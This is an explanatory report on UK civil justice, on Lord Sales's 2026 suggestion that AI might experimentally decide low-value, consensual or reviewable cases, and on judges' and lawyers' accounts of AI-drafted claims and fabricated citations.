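# Lord Sales on AI-written court claims and letting AI decide simple cases

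## How civil claims reach a judge, and what AI changes for people without lawyers

Civil justice is the part of a legal system that settles disputes, such as those over an unpaid bill or an unfair dismissal, instead of punishing crimes. In the UK people may bring or defend most civil cases without a lawyer, and the courts call those who do litigants in person. They used to write their own court papers, often badly, but a chatbot can now write them in seconds. In November 2026 Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, argued that people using AI in this way are flooding the courts, and that AI might decide some relatively simple cases in response. Assessing either part of his argument requires knowing what happens to a claim between its filing and the point when a judge looks at it, which most claims never reach.

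### The courts and tribunals

In the UK, England and Wales share a court system, while Scotland and Northern Ireland each run their own. The government's guide *Make a court claim for money* covers only England and Wales. Fees also differ, with separate scales in the Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service's *Court fees uplift from 1 April 2026* and the Department of Justice (Northern Ireland)'s *Court Fees from 1 April 2026* (2026).

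In England and Wales, most civil claims start in the county court, which has hearing centres in many towns. It mainly handles debt, and money claims made up over 80% of the claims it received in 2019, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Guide to Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2025). Most of the rest are about injuries, repossessions and the return of goods. Particularly important or complex cases go to the High Court, which also hears most judicial reviews, which challenge the lawfulness of a public body's actions.

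Tribunals are, in effect, specialist courts. Employment tribunals hear workers' claims against employers. The First-tier Tribunal hears appeals against government decisions, with separate chambers for benefits and for tax. The law firm Gowling WLG points out that employment tribunals have long dealt with litigants in person.

The county court and these tribunals mainly decide cases at first instance, meaning before any appeal. The Supreme Court hears final civil appeals from every part of the UK, on points of law that matter beyond the case at hand. Small debt claims almost never get that far. According to the UK Supreme Court, it has cost £1,470 since April 2026 to ask for permission to appeal there, and £9,500 to file a notice of appeal.

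### An unpaid invoice for £900

Suppose a self-employed decorator in Leeds has painted a hallway and the homeowner will not pay her £900 bill. She begins with a letter before claim, a formal letter that states the debt and sets a deadline. Legal Choices' consumer guidance, *Check if you can make a small claim*, calls this a good idea, while Shelter's *Money claims process under Part 7 Civil Procedure Rules* says a claimant must take the correct steps before going to court.

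If the letter fails, she fills in an online form with the homeowner's details, the sum and what happened, and pays £70. *Make a court claim for money* lists fees from £35 for the smallest claims to £455 for those just under £10,000, then 5% of the claim up to £200,000. She can add interest, usually at 8% a year, or £72 on this bill. People on low incomes can apply for help with the fee. Many court fees went up on 13 July 2026, but Gold (2026) noted in *Civil way* that the fees for starting a money claim and for a trial did not change.

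The court sends the claim to the homeowner, who has 14 days to respond. He can pay, admit the debt and ask for time, dispute some or all of it, or do nothing.

Most defendants take no action in the time available, according to the *Debt Management and Banking Manual* of HMRC, the tax authority, which has plenty of experience of suing debtors. The decorator can then ask for a default judgment, an order to pay that the court enters because the defendant has not defended the claim. Under *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998* (1998), a claimant who wants a fixed sum gets a default judgment by filing a request form, which court staff can process without a hearing. Nobody considers whether the painting was done well. Under *Part 12 Default Judgment*, the file goes on to a hearing centre only when the claimant has left the amount for the court to decide. The Law Gazette (2026) reported that 94% of judgments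 in April to June 2026 were default judgments.

Suppose the homeowner files a defence, arguing that the paint is peeling and he owes nothing. Both sides fill in a questionnaire, and because the claim is for £10,000 or less, they must attend free mediation. A mediator from the court service phones each side separately, for up to an hour, and tries to broker a settlement, which is binding if they reach one. A judge can later penalise a party who did not attend, even by throwing out their case.

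If mediation fails, a judge looks at the file, usually for the first time. The judge allocates the claim to a "track", a procedure matched to its size and difficulty, and tells the parties what to send and when. This claim goes to the small claims track. The Ministry of Justice's *Part 27*, the court rules for that track, sets the normal limit at £10,000. Lower limits apply to injury claims and to tenants' claims for repairs. Harassment or unlawful eviction claims about a home cannot use this track.

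The hearing costs the decorator another £85 under the fee scale in *Civil court fees (EX50)*. She may have to wait for it, because small claims that reached trial in spring 2026 had taken 41 weeks. The hearing is informal and lasts about an hour. The judge does not have to take evidence on oath and can limit cross-examination, but must give reasons. The parties get the decision the same day. A judge can also decide the case on the papers, without a hearing, but only if all the parties agree.

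Her fees so far come to £155, about 17% of the invoice, and she can recover them if she wins. The loser has 21 days to appeal on the ground that the judge made a mistake. *Court and tribunal fees* lists the fee for this as £151 since July. Few small claims go further. In one recent exception, Steven Orton sued Barclays for about £2,750 over payment protection insurance, and a dispute about costs went from a district judge in Middlesbrough to a circuit judge and then to the Court of Appeal, where Lady Justice Cockerill (2026) gave the main judgment in *Steven Orton v Barclays Bank UK PLC*. Even if the decorator wins, the homeowner may ignore the order, and she then pays another £96 to send bailiffs.

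The county court can handle a great many uncontested claims because a claim takes very little of a judge's time until someone defends it. The Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* lists 1.94 million claims for 2025, compared with 279,000 defended claims and 54,000 that went to trial.

### What used to hold claims back

In a 2016 review of the civil courts, Lord Briggs identified two main obstacles to small and moderate claims: the disproportionate cost of lawyers, and the risk of having to pay the other side's lawyers after losing. He discussed both again in *AI and Civil Justice* (Lord Briggs, 2026), a speech he gave as a Supreme Court justice. Court fees and the effort of bringing a claim also deterred people. A chatbot does not reduce these four obstacles equally.

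AI helps most with the cost of lawyers. On the small claims track a winner cannot normally recover legal fees, so hiring a lawyer can use up the money won. Orton gave up his claim twelve days before trial because paying a barrister would have taken most of what he stood to win. By the following month the bank's barrister had cost £850 plus VAT, more than the decorator's invoice. Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial intelligence could become the preferred judge of minor disputes* reports a more general point from Sir Geoffrey Vos, speaking as Master of the Rolls, the senior civil judge in England and Wales. He said that the cost and availability of lawyers used to restrict the number of claims, and that AI generates them for free.

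AI also reduces the effort of making a claim. Someone can describe a grievance in any order, and a chatbot will turn it into what Lord Briggs calls "passable Particulars of Claim", the document that sets out what happened and what the claimant wants. He expects some mistakes and invented material for now, but thinks the result is good enough for a litigant in person to start a claim. Chatbots also give legal advice, which he has tried himself. This may not change much for the decorator, since she could already have filled in a form about one unpaid bill. The gain is probably larger for people with a real grievance who could not have identified the legal right involved, such as an employee with a muddled history of unfair treatment.

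The court fee remains, but Lord Briggs rules out raising it to hold back demand. He cites the Supreme Court's 2017 *Unison* decision, which struck down employment tribunal fees because they kept people from bringing claims.

A claimant's risk of having to pay the other side's legal costs depends more on the court rules than on AI. Above the small claims track, the loser generally pays, and AI does not change that. Within the track, each side normally bears its own legal costs unless one has behaved unreasonably. The district judge ordered Orton to pay £2,132.88 because he dropped his case late. The Court of Appeal reversed the order, and Cockerill explained that neither losing nor withdrawing is unreasonable in itself, but bringing a claim with no prospect of success usually is. People could therefore be ordered to pay costs if they sue because a chatbot wrongly told them they had a strong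 case. For an honest claimant with an arguable small claim, this risk was already low. The larger obstacles were paying for a lawyer and the effort of bringing a claim, both of which AI reduces.

AI does not remove the other work involved in bringing a claim. The decorator still has to find her photographs and messages, wait for a hearing date, attend the hearing, and collect the money afterwards.

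The debate about AI-written claims tends to overlook defendants, who can use the same chatbots. About one in seven county court claims was defended in 2025. If AI helped raise that to one in five, the number of defended cases would rise by 40% even if the number of claims stayed the same. Some of those defences would be good ones that people would once have been too daunted to write.

### Three things "flood" can mean

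The plainest meaning is more claims, which are easy to count. The county court received a record 571,250 in April to June 2026, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026). In *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, Guy and Tomlinson (2026) note that a rise may reflect better access to the courts as well as strain on them, and they treat AI's role as an open question.

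"Flood" can also mean longer documents in each claim. A one-page complaint can become twenty pages with headings, legal tests and citations, some of which may refer to cases or passages that do not exist. Counting claims does not capture this added length. Gowling WLG says that AI tools make documents broader in scope and harder to triage, though the firm advises companies on defending such claims and has some interest in the problem. Local Government Lawyer's *Courts must prepare for a surge in AI-generated claims* reports that Vos has warned of growth in both the number and the complexity of claims. AI can draft a claim in seconds, but judges and court staff, according to Lord Briggs, take orders of magnitude longer just to read and respond to it.

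A litigant can also make applications within a claim, which ask the court for an order, for instance to extend a deadline, throw out part of the other side's case, or cancel a default judgment. A chatbot makes it easy to write one application after another, and someone, often a judge, has to decide each one.

Court fees put some check on applications and a weaker one on small claims, at least for people who do not qualify for help with fees, but they do not limit length, because extra pages cost nothing. Another £900 claim costs £70. A general application costs £321 if the other side has notice of it and £126 if it does not, on the July 2026 scale in *Court and tribunal fees*. The small claims rules help a little by removing formal disclosure of documents and several other procedures that parties argue about in other cases.

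### AI adjudication and AI assistance

Courts can use AI too. AI assistance means that a system summarises, researches or drafts for a human judge, who makes the decision. In AI adjudication, the system decides the dispute, with or without later review by a human judge.

Whittaker's *AI and the Civil Justice System* describes a published decision from 2025, the tax case *Evans v HMRC*, in which the tribunal judge used AI to summarise documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and did not use AI for legal research. Official policy in England and Wales allows AI to support court work but not to replace judicial decision-making, according to a position statement from the judiciary that Scottish Legal News' *England* covered in October 2026.

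The line between AI assisting a judge and AI deciding a case can blur in practice. Lord Briggs imagines an AI system that works through a whole case, reaches a decision and drafts the judgment, while the judge approves the plan and reviews the draft. Formally, the judge has decided the case, but if the judge seldom changes anything, the signature seems to be the only difference from letting the AI decide. Lord Briggs asks whether litigants would really be getting the human judge they expect.

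A default judgment needs neither a judge nor AI, because nobody weighs the two sides of the dispute. AI adjudication would matter for claims like the decorator's once the homeowner says that the paint is peeling. AI assistance might give the judge a one-page summary of the messages and photographs before the hearing, while AI adjudication would mean that a system decides whether the homeowner has to pay. Lord Briggs doubts that assistance alone can raise the courts' productivity nearly enough to cope with the claims he expects, so he treats replacing the judge, at least in some cases, as a question the public will have to answer.

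## What Lord Sales argued in November 2026

Philip Sales, who sits as Lord Sales, has been deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, its second most senior judge, since January 2026. New Law Journal reported his appointment to succeed Lord Hodge. Before becoming a judge, he was the government's main outside barrister in civil cases for eleven years, defending ministers' decisions in court. In 2016 he and two other judges ruled that ministers needed Parliament's approval to start leaving the European Union. Newspapers attacked all three, and he said in a later interview, Counsel's *Lord Sales reflections on legal life*, that his main concern had been for the legal system. His views on AI borrow heavily from the law on how courts supervise officials, which his background helps to explain.

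*Sales* (Hilborne, 2026), a Legal Futures article of 24 November, reports a talk Lord Sales gave at a conference on AI and the legal profession, held at the law firm DAC Beachcroft. Most of the article is about how lawyers and judges learn their trade. Only a few sentences cover AI adjudication, and Lord Sales hedged nearly all of them. He said there "may be contexts" in which experiments would be easier, and that one arrangement suggested "an interesting possible model". A serving judge has good reason to be careful here, since a dispute about AI adjudication could end up in his own court.

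The talk changed no rules, and a trial of AI adjudication would need new ones at the very least.

### The flood and the simple cases

Lord Sales clearly suggested that AI could decide some cases. It is less clear that he claimed people using AI are flooding the courts. In Hilborne's account of his remarks on AI deciding cases, he does not mention litigants in person or a rise in claims, or present AI adjudication as a remedy for overloaded courts. He may have made the connection on another occasion, but this talk is not evidence that he did.

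The word "tsunami", which often comes up in this debate, is in the title of the speech Lord Briggs gave in Oxford in May 2026. "Simple cases" comes from *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases*, in which Janes (2026) reported that Joanna Smith, a High Court judge, had told a London conference there was "definitely scope" for AI in decision-making. Her examples were straightforward cases such as traffic or parking disputes. The closest phrase in Lord Sales's talk is "low-value civil disputes".

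A claim's value often doesn't indicate how simple it is to decide. A £600 claim over a broken fence may depend on where a boundary ran fifty years ago, while a £2 million loan default can sometimes be decided by reading one bank statement. Courts would therefore give AI a different set of cases if they selected for simplicity rather than low value.

The argument that AI should decide simple cases because AI-written claims are flooding the courts combines remarks by several judges, but it is still worth considering as a whole. Lord Sales addresses which cases AI could lawfully and sensibly decide. If Briggs is right about the numbers, the courts will need to answer that question fairly soon.

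### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. People using AI are bringing claims, or soon will be, faster than the courts can deal with them. *Briggs argues this. Lord Sales does not rely on it in his reported remarks on AI adjudication.*
2. Human judges cannot keep up, even with AI assistance. *This too comes from Briggs.*
3. The law can accept a first-instance decision from an AI system if the parties agree to it or a human court can review it. *Lord Sales supported this by pointing to existing case law.*
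4. AI would decide such cases well enough. *He assumed that this was plausible enough to test.*
5. Reviewing AI decisions would take judges less time than deciding the cases themselves. *This is an unstated assumption.*
6. Enough human judges would have the skill to do the reviewing. *He doubts this himself, unless training changes.*

Conclusion: the courts should experiment with AI adjudication in those cases.

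Lord Sales argued mainly for the legal premise. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal. He said that a "properly informed and voluntary waiver" (a free choice to give up a right) already has a recognised place in article 6 case law, and that the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg accepts first decisions by specialist administrators if a court supervises them appropriately. Those rulings concerned people who gave up a hearing or decisions made by human officials, so applying them to an AI system takes a further legal step.

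Because Lord Sales proposes "experimentation", he does not have to know that AI decides cases well, only that it might. But waiver and review matter only if AI decides real disputes in the experiment. A court could instead test an AI system on cases that judges have already decided and compare the results, which would not require anyone to give up a right. That would be the obvious place to start, and the strength of his proposal depends a good deal on how well AI does in such tests.

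Lord Sales's argument depends less on a flood of AI-written claims than it seems to. If those claims turned out to be a minor nuisance, people would still wait many months for a small claims trial, and faster decisions would still be worth having. But the argument would lose its urgency, and with it the case for accepting a worse decision-maker because the alternative is no decision at all. Poor AI decisions would weaken the argument more, because waiver and review can limit the harm from a bad decision-maker but are not a reason to appoint one.

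Letting AI decide simple cases might not save judges much time. A chatbot can write a challenge to an AI decision as easily as it can write a claim, and losing parties may be more willing to believe that a machine got the case wrong than that a judge did. If most losers asked for a human to review the decision, the courts would have added a stage to each case and removed very little work.

### The kinds of case he named

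Lord Sales began by saying that parties might voluntarily agree that AI should determine "a particular class of dispute". This wording suggests an agreement made in advance. For example, two motor insurers that argue over thousands of small repair bills a year could agree to send every one below £5,000 to an AI system. Both would know what they were giving up, and each would win some disputes and lose others, so neither would have much reason to fear an occasional mistake.

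A phone company writes its customers' contracts, so it could add a clause letting AI decide disputes, and few customers would notice it. English law already restricts this kind of consent in private arbitration, where the parties agree to have someone other than a court decide their dispute. A term that commits a consumer to arbitration is automatically unfair if the claim is for £5,000 or less. By analogy, consent to an AI decision would be "properly informed and voluntary" only if the customer did more than tick a box, and probably only if they made the choice after the dispute had arisen.

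Under his other route, which does not need consent, AI "might also operate as a specialist first-instance decision-maker", with a human court to review its decisions. He suggested this for "regulatory, planning or welfare determinations", where officials already make the first decision and people who disagree can go to a tribunal or court. Regulatory decisions include refusing a licence or fining a business for breaking its licence conditions.

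How much protection this gives depends on what the human court reviews. In a full rehearing, a judge looks at all the evidence and reaches a fresh decision. In a review of lawfulness, the judge asks whether the decision-maker applied the right law, followed a fair procedure and reached a conclusion that was reasonably open to it. A decision can pass that test even if the judge would have decided the other way. Lord Sales spoke of "appropriate judicial supervision", which could mean either. A full rehearing protects the losing party better but takes more of the judge's time, so the choice largely determines how fair and how useful his model is.

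Lord Sales called low-value civil disputes "another obvious possible field of experimentation". He set no upper limit on their value, although the £10,000 ceiling of the small claims track would be a natural limit in England and Wales. It is also unclear whether he would require both parties to agree, rely on review, or do both.

Lord Sales excluded only serious crime. "More serious criminal proceedings are plainly a very different matter", he said, presumably because a defendant can go to prison.

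The cases on this list all offer some protection to the person who loses. Lord Sales would try AI where the parties have agreed to it, where the loser can turn to a human court, or where the sum at stake is small. He gives little weight to simplicity, since he included planning decisions, which can involve hundreds of pages of evidence and difficult judgements about what a street should look like. Smith's examples, by contrast, are cases in which AI is unlikely to go wrong. Someone designing a pilot would do well to choose cases where AI is unlikely to go wrong and the loser is protected if it does.

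### Five cases sorted

The table applies his categories to five ordinary disputes, on the assumption that they arise in England.

| Case | Category | Could AI decide it? | What he left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private parking charge | Low-value civil dispute | Yes, as an experiment | Whether the driver must agree |
| Disputed £900 invoice | Low-value civil dispute | Yes, as an experiment | Whether both sides must agree, and what review the loser gets |
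| Benefit overpayment | Welfare decision | Yes, with human review | Whether AI replaces the official or the tribunal |
| Planning refusal | Planning decision | Yes, with human review | Whether AI replaces the council or the inspector |
| Assault charge | Criminal proceedings | No, if the charge is serious | Minor assaults |

The parking charge is the easiest case. A private operator has to bring a civil claim to recover the charge, usually for a small sum, and the evidence is mostly photographs and time stamps. Drivers appeal a council's penalty notice to an independent adjudicator instead, but it would still fit Lord Sales's regulatory category. Even a low-value parking claim can raise an important legal question. In 2015 the Supreme Court used an £85 parking charge to restate the law on when a contractual penalty is enforceable. If AI had decided that case and the driver had accepted the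 decision and paid, nobody would have tested the point.

The decorator in Leeds is claiming £900 on an invoice, and the homeowner now says the paint is peeling. The sum is small, but the AI system would have to decide whose account of the job to believe. Consent is the practical difficulty, because the decorator wants a quick decision and would probably accept one from an AI system, while the homeowner still has his £900, loses nothing by waiting and has good reason to insist on a judge. If both must agree, AI will seldom decide the many debt claims in which one side benefits from delay. If the homeowner's agreement is unnecessary, protection for the losing party depends entirely on review, and Lord Sales did not say what review that party should get in a small civil claim.

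In the benefit overpayment example, it is unclear which human the AI system would replace. Suppose the Department for Work and Pensions tells a man that it has paid him £1,400 too much and wants it back. An official makes that decision, a second official reconsiders it if he objects, and he can then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which looks at the facts afresh. He can appeal further to the Upper Tribunal only on a point of law. If AI takes over the official's job, the man keeps his human tribunal, but the tribunal still has as many appeals to hear. If AI takes over the First-tier Tribunal's job, judges save time, but the man can reach a human judge only in the Upper Tribunal, which cannot normally reopen the facts. Lord Sales called the AI system a "first-instance decision-maker" but also compared it with an administrator, which suggests a different job.

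A planning refusal raises the same problem in a milder form. When a council refuses permission for a loft conversion, the owner can appeal to a planning inspector, who decides on the merits whether the council was right. The High Court can then review the inspector's decision, but only on legal grounds. An AI inspector would fit Lord Sales's model almost exactly, because human inspectors already work under the kind of supervision he described. He did not discuss the neighbours. Those who object to the loft are not parties to the appeal and have not agreed on who decides it, but they live with the result.

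Lord Sales would keep AI away from cases of causing grievous bodily harm with intent, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. But he excluded only the "more serious" proceedings and left open what should happen to the rest, such as common assault. That offence, which includes a shove outside a pub, goes to a magistrates' court and carries at most six months. It would be unfair to read this as support for AI magistrates, but a single magistrate already deals with many minor offences on the papers, including watching television without a licence, and someone will eventually ask why AI could not do the same.

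Other common disputes do not fit his list. An unfair dismissal claim can be worth a year's pay, so it is hardly low-value, and it is neither a welfare decision nor a regulatory one. An eviction for unpaid rent can be simple, and the arrears may be less than the decorator's invoice, but the tenant could lose their home. The amount of money in dispute is a poor guide to how much a case matters to the person in it, since £900 is trivial to a bank but may be the decorator's rent for the month.

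### Who would check the AI

Lord Sales spent most of the talk warning that reliance on AI could stop lawyers developing their skills, which creates a problem for his own proposal. He said lawyers learn by reading fifty cases and gradually seeing which ones matter, by having a senior colleague criticise their draft notes, and by making bad points and finding out why they are bad. Firms now give this work to AI because junior lawyers do it slowly and expensively. A firm that does so may raise its productivity this year, he said, "while quietly failing to generate and develop its own human capital" for the next ten.

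Judges face the same risk, he said, because "critical faculties will atrophy" if AI does their research, analysis and writing. He argued that it would be unsustainable for the courts to insist that a human check every AI-written judgment while removing the training humans need to do it.

Whether he is right depends on what checking involves. Anyone can catch a fabricated citation by looking the case up, but a bad decision is harder to catch. Suppose an AI system rules for the homeowner because the photographs show peeling paint. Everything in the judgment is accurate, but it leaves out one of sixty text messages, in which the decorator warned him that the plaster was damp and he told her to paint it anyway. A reviewer who reads only the judgment will approve it, while one who has spent years learning how "facts emerge untidily from documents", as Lord Sales put it, might go through the messages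 and find the warning.

Both of his safeguards are vulnerable to this, though not equally. Parties who have agreed to an AI decision may accept its mistakes. But in his model for planning and welfare decisions, the only reason to think the arrangement fair is that a human court can review the result. If the judges can no longer tell a sound decision from a well-written one, their review no longer protects anyone.

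His argument also implies that giving low-value disputes to AI would remove much of the practice through which new judges learn. In England and Wales, district judges hear most small claims, and many of those hearings go to deputies, who are lawyers sitting part-time. Sitting as a deputy is a normal first step towards a full-time judgeship, so many judges first learn to run a hearing, weigh two unreliable accounts and give reasons to the losing party by hearing small claims. Years later, the loss of this practice would affect the courts that review the AI system's decisions.

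AI assistance also threatens judges' skills, and may well do so more than AI adjudication. A judge who approves AI drafts all day is no longer doing the research and writing that Lord Sales thinks keep a judge sharp. Under AI adjudication, the remaining judges could still work through challenged cases from scratch, and might have more time to do so carefully because AI would handle the routine claims. Refusing to let AI decide cases would not protect judges' skills if judges relied on it for everything short of the decision.

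As a remedy, he suggested "protected parts of legal education and professional development" in which people have to research, draft and reason without AI. He thought judicial training might need something similar. He also said law firms might employ fewer lawyers but invest much more in a small "expert cadre" able to question what AI produces. He conceded that this could be economically uncomfortable.

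If AI adjudication works as its supporters hope, the courts will issue more decisions than before, and a smaller group of experts will have to review the ones people challenge. Someone also has to pay to train those experts. A law firm that spends heavily on training a junior lawyer may lose her to a rival or to the bench, so each firm has an incentive to leave the training to others. The courts could fund training for judges, but they recruit most of them from the firms.

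Lord Sales was making a prediction, and in Hilborne's account he offered no measurements of judges or lawyers losing skill. The mechanism is plausible but slow. A two-year pilot of AI adjudication would not detect the effect, because every judge reviewing the results would have trained in the old way.

### What he had said before

Lord Sales has lectured on automated decisions since at least 2019, though mainly on decisions by government. *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law* (Sales, 2021) is based on a lecture he gave on 12 November 2019, and he thanked Richard Susskind, a prominent advocate of online courts, for comments on a draft. According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sales calls for regulation of artificial intelligence*, he said that algorithms and AI posed "grave threats", could encode "unspoken biases", and could nullify concepts such as fairness, justice and mercy.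 He wanted an expert commission to counter these threats.

By 2023 he was saying more about the benefits. In *Information Law and Automated Governance* (Sales, 2023), a conference address, he listed four main ones, including speed and lower labour costs, greater accuracy, and a good audit trail for anyone reviewing a decision. On accuracy, he cited research that found HART, a tool Durham police used to predict reoffending, was more accurate than experienced officers.

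Accuracy and the audit trail are both hard to apply to court decisions. Researchers can test a prediction about reoffending by waiting to see who reoffends, but no later event will show whether the homeowner owed £900. A conventional program can log each rule it applies, but the reasons a language model writes for its decision may not be a record of how it reached that decision.

He returned to government decisions in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (Sales, 2024), a paper for a conference in Italy, and in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (Sales, 2025), a lecture in Singapore. The conference paper opens with the "huge efficiency savings" on offer, then turns to the risks, including greater state power over individuals. In November 2025 he addressed the government's lawyers in *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025). He again began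 with the savings, reusing a sentence about AI making countless public sector tasks "better, faster and cheaper". He also quoted the prime minister, Keir Starmer, calling AI the "defining opportunity of our generation".

A year later, at DAC Beachcroft, Lord Sales considered AI doing some of the courts' own work, including disputes between private citizens in which the state has no side. This was the biggest change from his lectures on government, in which the state used AI and judges kept it within the law. He had also become warmer about the technology, which he said could be "an extraordinarily powerful servant of the rule of law". That is very different from the earlier language about nullifying justice and mercy, though some of the difference may be down to the audience.

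Lord Sales's concern about how AI affects the people who use it has changed little since 2019. He warned then that code could gain a grip on human thinking that "reduces human capacities and diminishes political choice", as Scottish Legal News reported. In 2026 he was concerned about the capacities of lawyers and judges.

The expert commission of 2019 would fill a gap in the model he described in 2026, where a human court gets involved only after the AI system has decided. A court reviews a decision only if somebody challenges it, and people seldom challenge a decision that costs them £60. An AI system that consistently misread a common parking contract could be wrong thousands of times before a judge saw a case. Experts who tested the system before it decided any cases would be more likely to catch the mistake.

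## What judges, lawyers and reported cases say about AI-written claims

Several judges have argued in speeches that AI-written claims are overwhelming the courts, though Lord Sales did not make that argument himself. Lawyers describe similar experiences in practice. These accounts mix observations with predictions, often within a few sentences. The best-known warning, Lord Briggs's "tsunami", is a prediction.

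### Lord Briggs's forecast

Lord Briggs told an Oxford audience in May 2026 that AI would probably bring a tsunami of small and moderate civil claims by litigants in person. He called it "impending" and gave no figures for claims the courts had already received.

He welcomes the help that chatbots give people without lawyers, but more claims lead to more justice only if somebody decides them within a reasonable time. Otherwise they join a queue, as Crown Court cases have done.

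Briggs thinks the courts could once realistically have hired more judges and staff to handle extra claims. Ten years ago the civil courts made an operating surplus of about £100 million a year, so the extra claims might have paid for the people to handle them. The pandemic wiped out the surplus, and it has not come back. Taxpayers would now have to fund any expansion, and he doubts they will, partly because the criminal courts have a stronger call on the money. In his view, the courts will therefore have to automate their own response to AI-written claims or be overwhelmed. He does not expect AI assistance to save enough time, so he asks whether AI should replace the judge in some cases.

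The step about money is the least secure, because it is a guess about politics. Briggs more or less accepts this. He calls the use of AI in place of judges a "democratic question", which judges should not settle for themselves and which is partly about how much the public will pay to keep humans. He guesses that the average taxpayer would let a robot decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle sold on eBay, but would want a human judge if they stood to lose their liberty, their home, access to their children or their solvency.

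Briggs draws the line in a different place from Lord Sales, who looked mainly at consent, review and the sum in dispute. Under Briggs's approach, a tenant facing eviction would get a human judge however small the arrears, which seems closer to what people care about. But his evidence for this is thin, because he formed his view of public opinion in discussions during his 2016 review, before chatbots were widely used. An opinion poll would be more useful.

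Briggs doubts that AI will equal human judges "any time soon, if ever", and points out that the companies behind it are mostly American and owe no loyalty to the UK. He raises the subject now because courts are slow to prepare. In 2016 he called for a committee to write the rules for online courts. One was eventually created, but it had not issued any rules by May 2026.

### A surge to come and a boom already here

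Sir Geoffrey Vos had made a similar forecast in a speech at the Old Bailey on 4 February. Local Government Lawyer reported his view that generative AI would dramatically increase the number of civil, family and tribunal claims. He said that people with a grievance now make ChatGPT or Copilot their "first port of call", where they once relied on lawyers.

Vos expected AI to turn people's grievances into *arguable* claims. A judge can dismiss a hopeless claim fairly quickly, but an arguable one needs evidence, a hearing and a reasoned decision, so a court could cope with many hopeless claims and still struggle with a smaller number of arguable ones. Vos thought low cost alone would lead courts to adopt AI, but he wanted human judges to stay "front and centre" of final decisions that affect people's lives. He also asked when parties should be able to consent to a decision by a machine, a question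 Lord Sales took up in November.

Dame Victoria Sharp was president of the King's Bench Division, the part of the High Court that hears most judicial reviews. Rozenberg noted in *Intelligence v Independence* that she was about to retire. In a June 2026 lecture, which the Judiciary of England and Wales published as *Without Fear or Favour*, she said that every jurisdiction, including her own courts, was already experiencing "a boom in lengthy applications" from litigants in person and sometimes from poorly qualified advisers. Many were legally weak, but a judge still had to appraise each one carefully.

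Sharp gave no numbers, but she ran the courts she was talking about, so she is a better witness to their workload than someone predicting it from outside. However, she complained about long applications rather than extra claims.

She also said that courts were already dealing with invented cases and quotations. Her warning about invented *evidence* was more speculative. She said an ordinary litigant with a smartphone may now be able to forge an email chain, a voicemail or a CCTV clip, but she gave no example of someone who had done so. In the decorator's case, the homeowner could generate a convincing photograph of peeling paint, or dismiss her genuine photograph of a well-painted hallway as a fake. Neither would pay an expert to examine a picture in a dispute over £900. A judge at a hearing can at least question the person who claims to have taken the photograph, which is harder for anyone,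 human or AI, who decides the case on the papers.

Sharp thought it would be "irresponsible not to use AI" for jobs such as transcription and listing. But she objected to presenting AI as a substitute for public investment in the courts, which is close to what Briggs fears will happen by default. She also wanted to know what criteria a system would use to pick out "low complexity" claims. Anyone who proposes AI for simple cases has to answer that question, because someone must decide that a case is simple before it is heard.

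By the autumn, other senior figures were describing the problem as one that already existed. Rose (2026) reported in *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* that Sir Colin Birss, the incoming Master of the Rolls, wanted to help judges who were struggling with AI-drafted claims. Robert Buckland, a former Lord Chancellor, said that AI had changed the "economics of litigation", according to So (2026) in *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation*.

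### What lawyers see

In Law360's *Property Lawyers Battle Flood Of AI-Generated Claims*, property lawyers say they already face a surge of long and often meritless AI-generated challenges in landlord and tenant disputes, planning objections and judicial reviews of infrastructure projects. They say these challenges clog the system, strain budgets and mix valid grievances with invented law.

Only some of this reaches a court. Residents send planning objections to the council, so a fifty-page objection to a loft conversion takes up a planning officer's time, but not a judge's unless someone later challenges the decision. The complaint about mixed-up grievances is more relevant to courts. If a tenant has a good point about damp and a chatbot adds nine bad points about human rights, the landlord's lawyer has to answer all ten, and the judge has to find the good one.

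The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper gives a similar account in *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal*, saying that workers now routinely use AI to draft grievances, early conciliation documents and tribunal claim forms. It holds AI responsible "to a considerable extent" for the rise in litigants in person, but its figure of one case in three comes from 2023, when chatbots were new. The firm also mentions the lack of legal aid in employment tribunals, which is a much older reason to go without a lawyer.

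These descriptions come from people who handle the documents every week, and there is no reason to think they are invented. But their view is partial. Lawyers who act for landlords, developers and employers see AI-written claims as something their clients must pay to answer. They have less reason to notice a claimant who used AI to write a short, accurate letter and got a sensible settlement.

### A hundred fabricated citations

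There is firmer evidence of fabricated citations, because judges who find them often say so in their judgments. Matthew Lee (2026), a barrister at Doughty Street Chambers, announced on 28 October in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that he had collected 100 such incidents. In February 2025 he knew of two or three UK cases and assumed, wrongly he now says, that better technology would soon make the problem insignificant.

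Lee's count stood at 12 incidents in August 2025, according to a list of articles from Doughty Street Chambers. VinciWorks' *The increasing legal liability of AI hallucinations* put the UK total at 24 by the end of that November. On these figures, the next eleven months added about seven a month, roughly double the pace of autumn 2025. Some of the increase is probably because judges and opposing lawyers have learned to check.

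Lee's 100 entries include confirmed, suspected and disputed errors, and some false citations that may have nothing to do with AI. He warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI or acted dishonestly, and that 100 entries may not mean 100 separate judgments. The international database described in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is stricter, generally including a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material.

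On Lee's provisional figures, litigants in person account for 64% of the entries and lawyers for 18%. The other 18% are mixed, unclear or involve someone else. Lee counts lawyers who represent themselves, and companies without a lawyer, as litigants in person. He says his percentages do not establish rates of error. Comparing how careless the two groups are would require the number of AI-assisted documents each group files, which nobody has.

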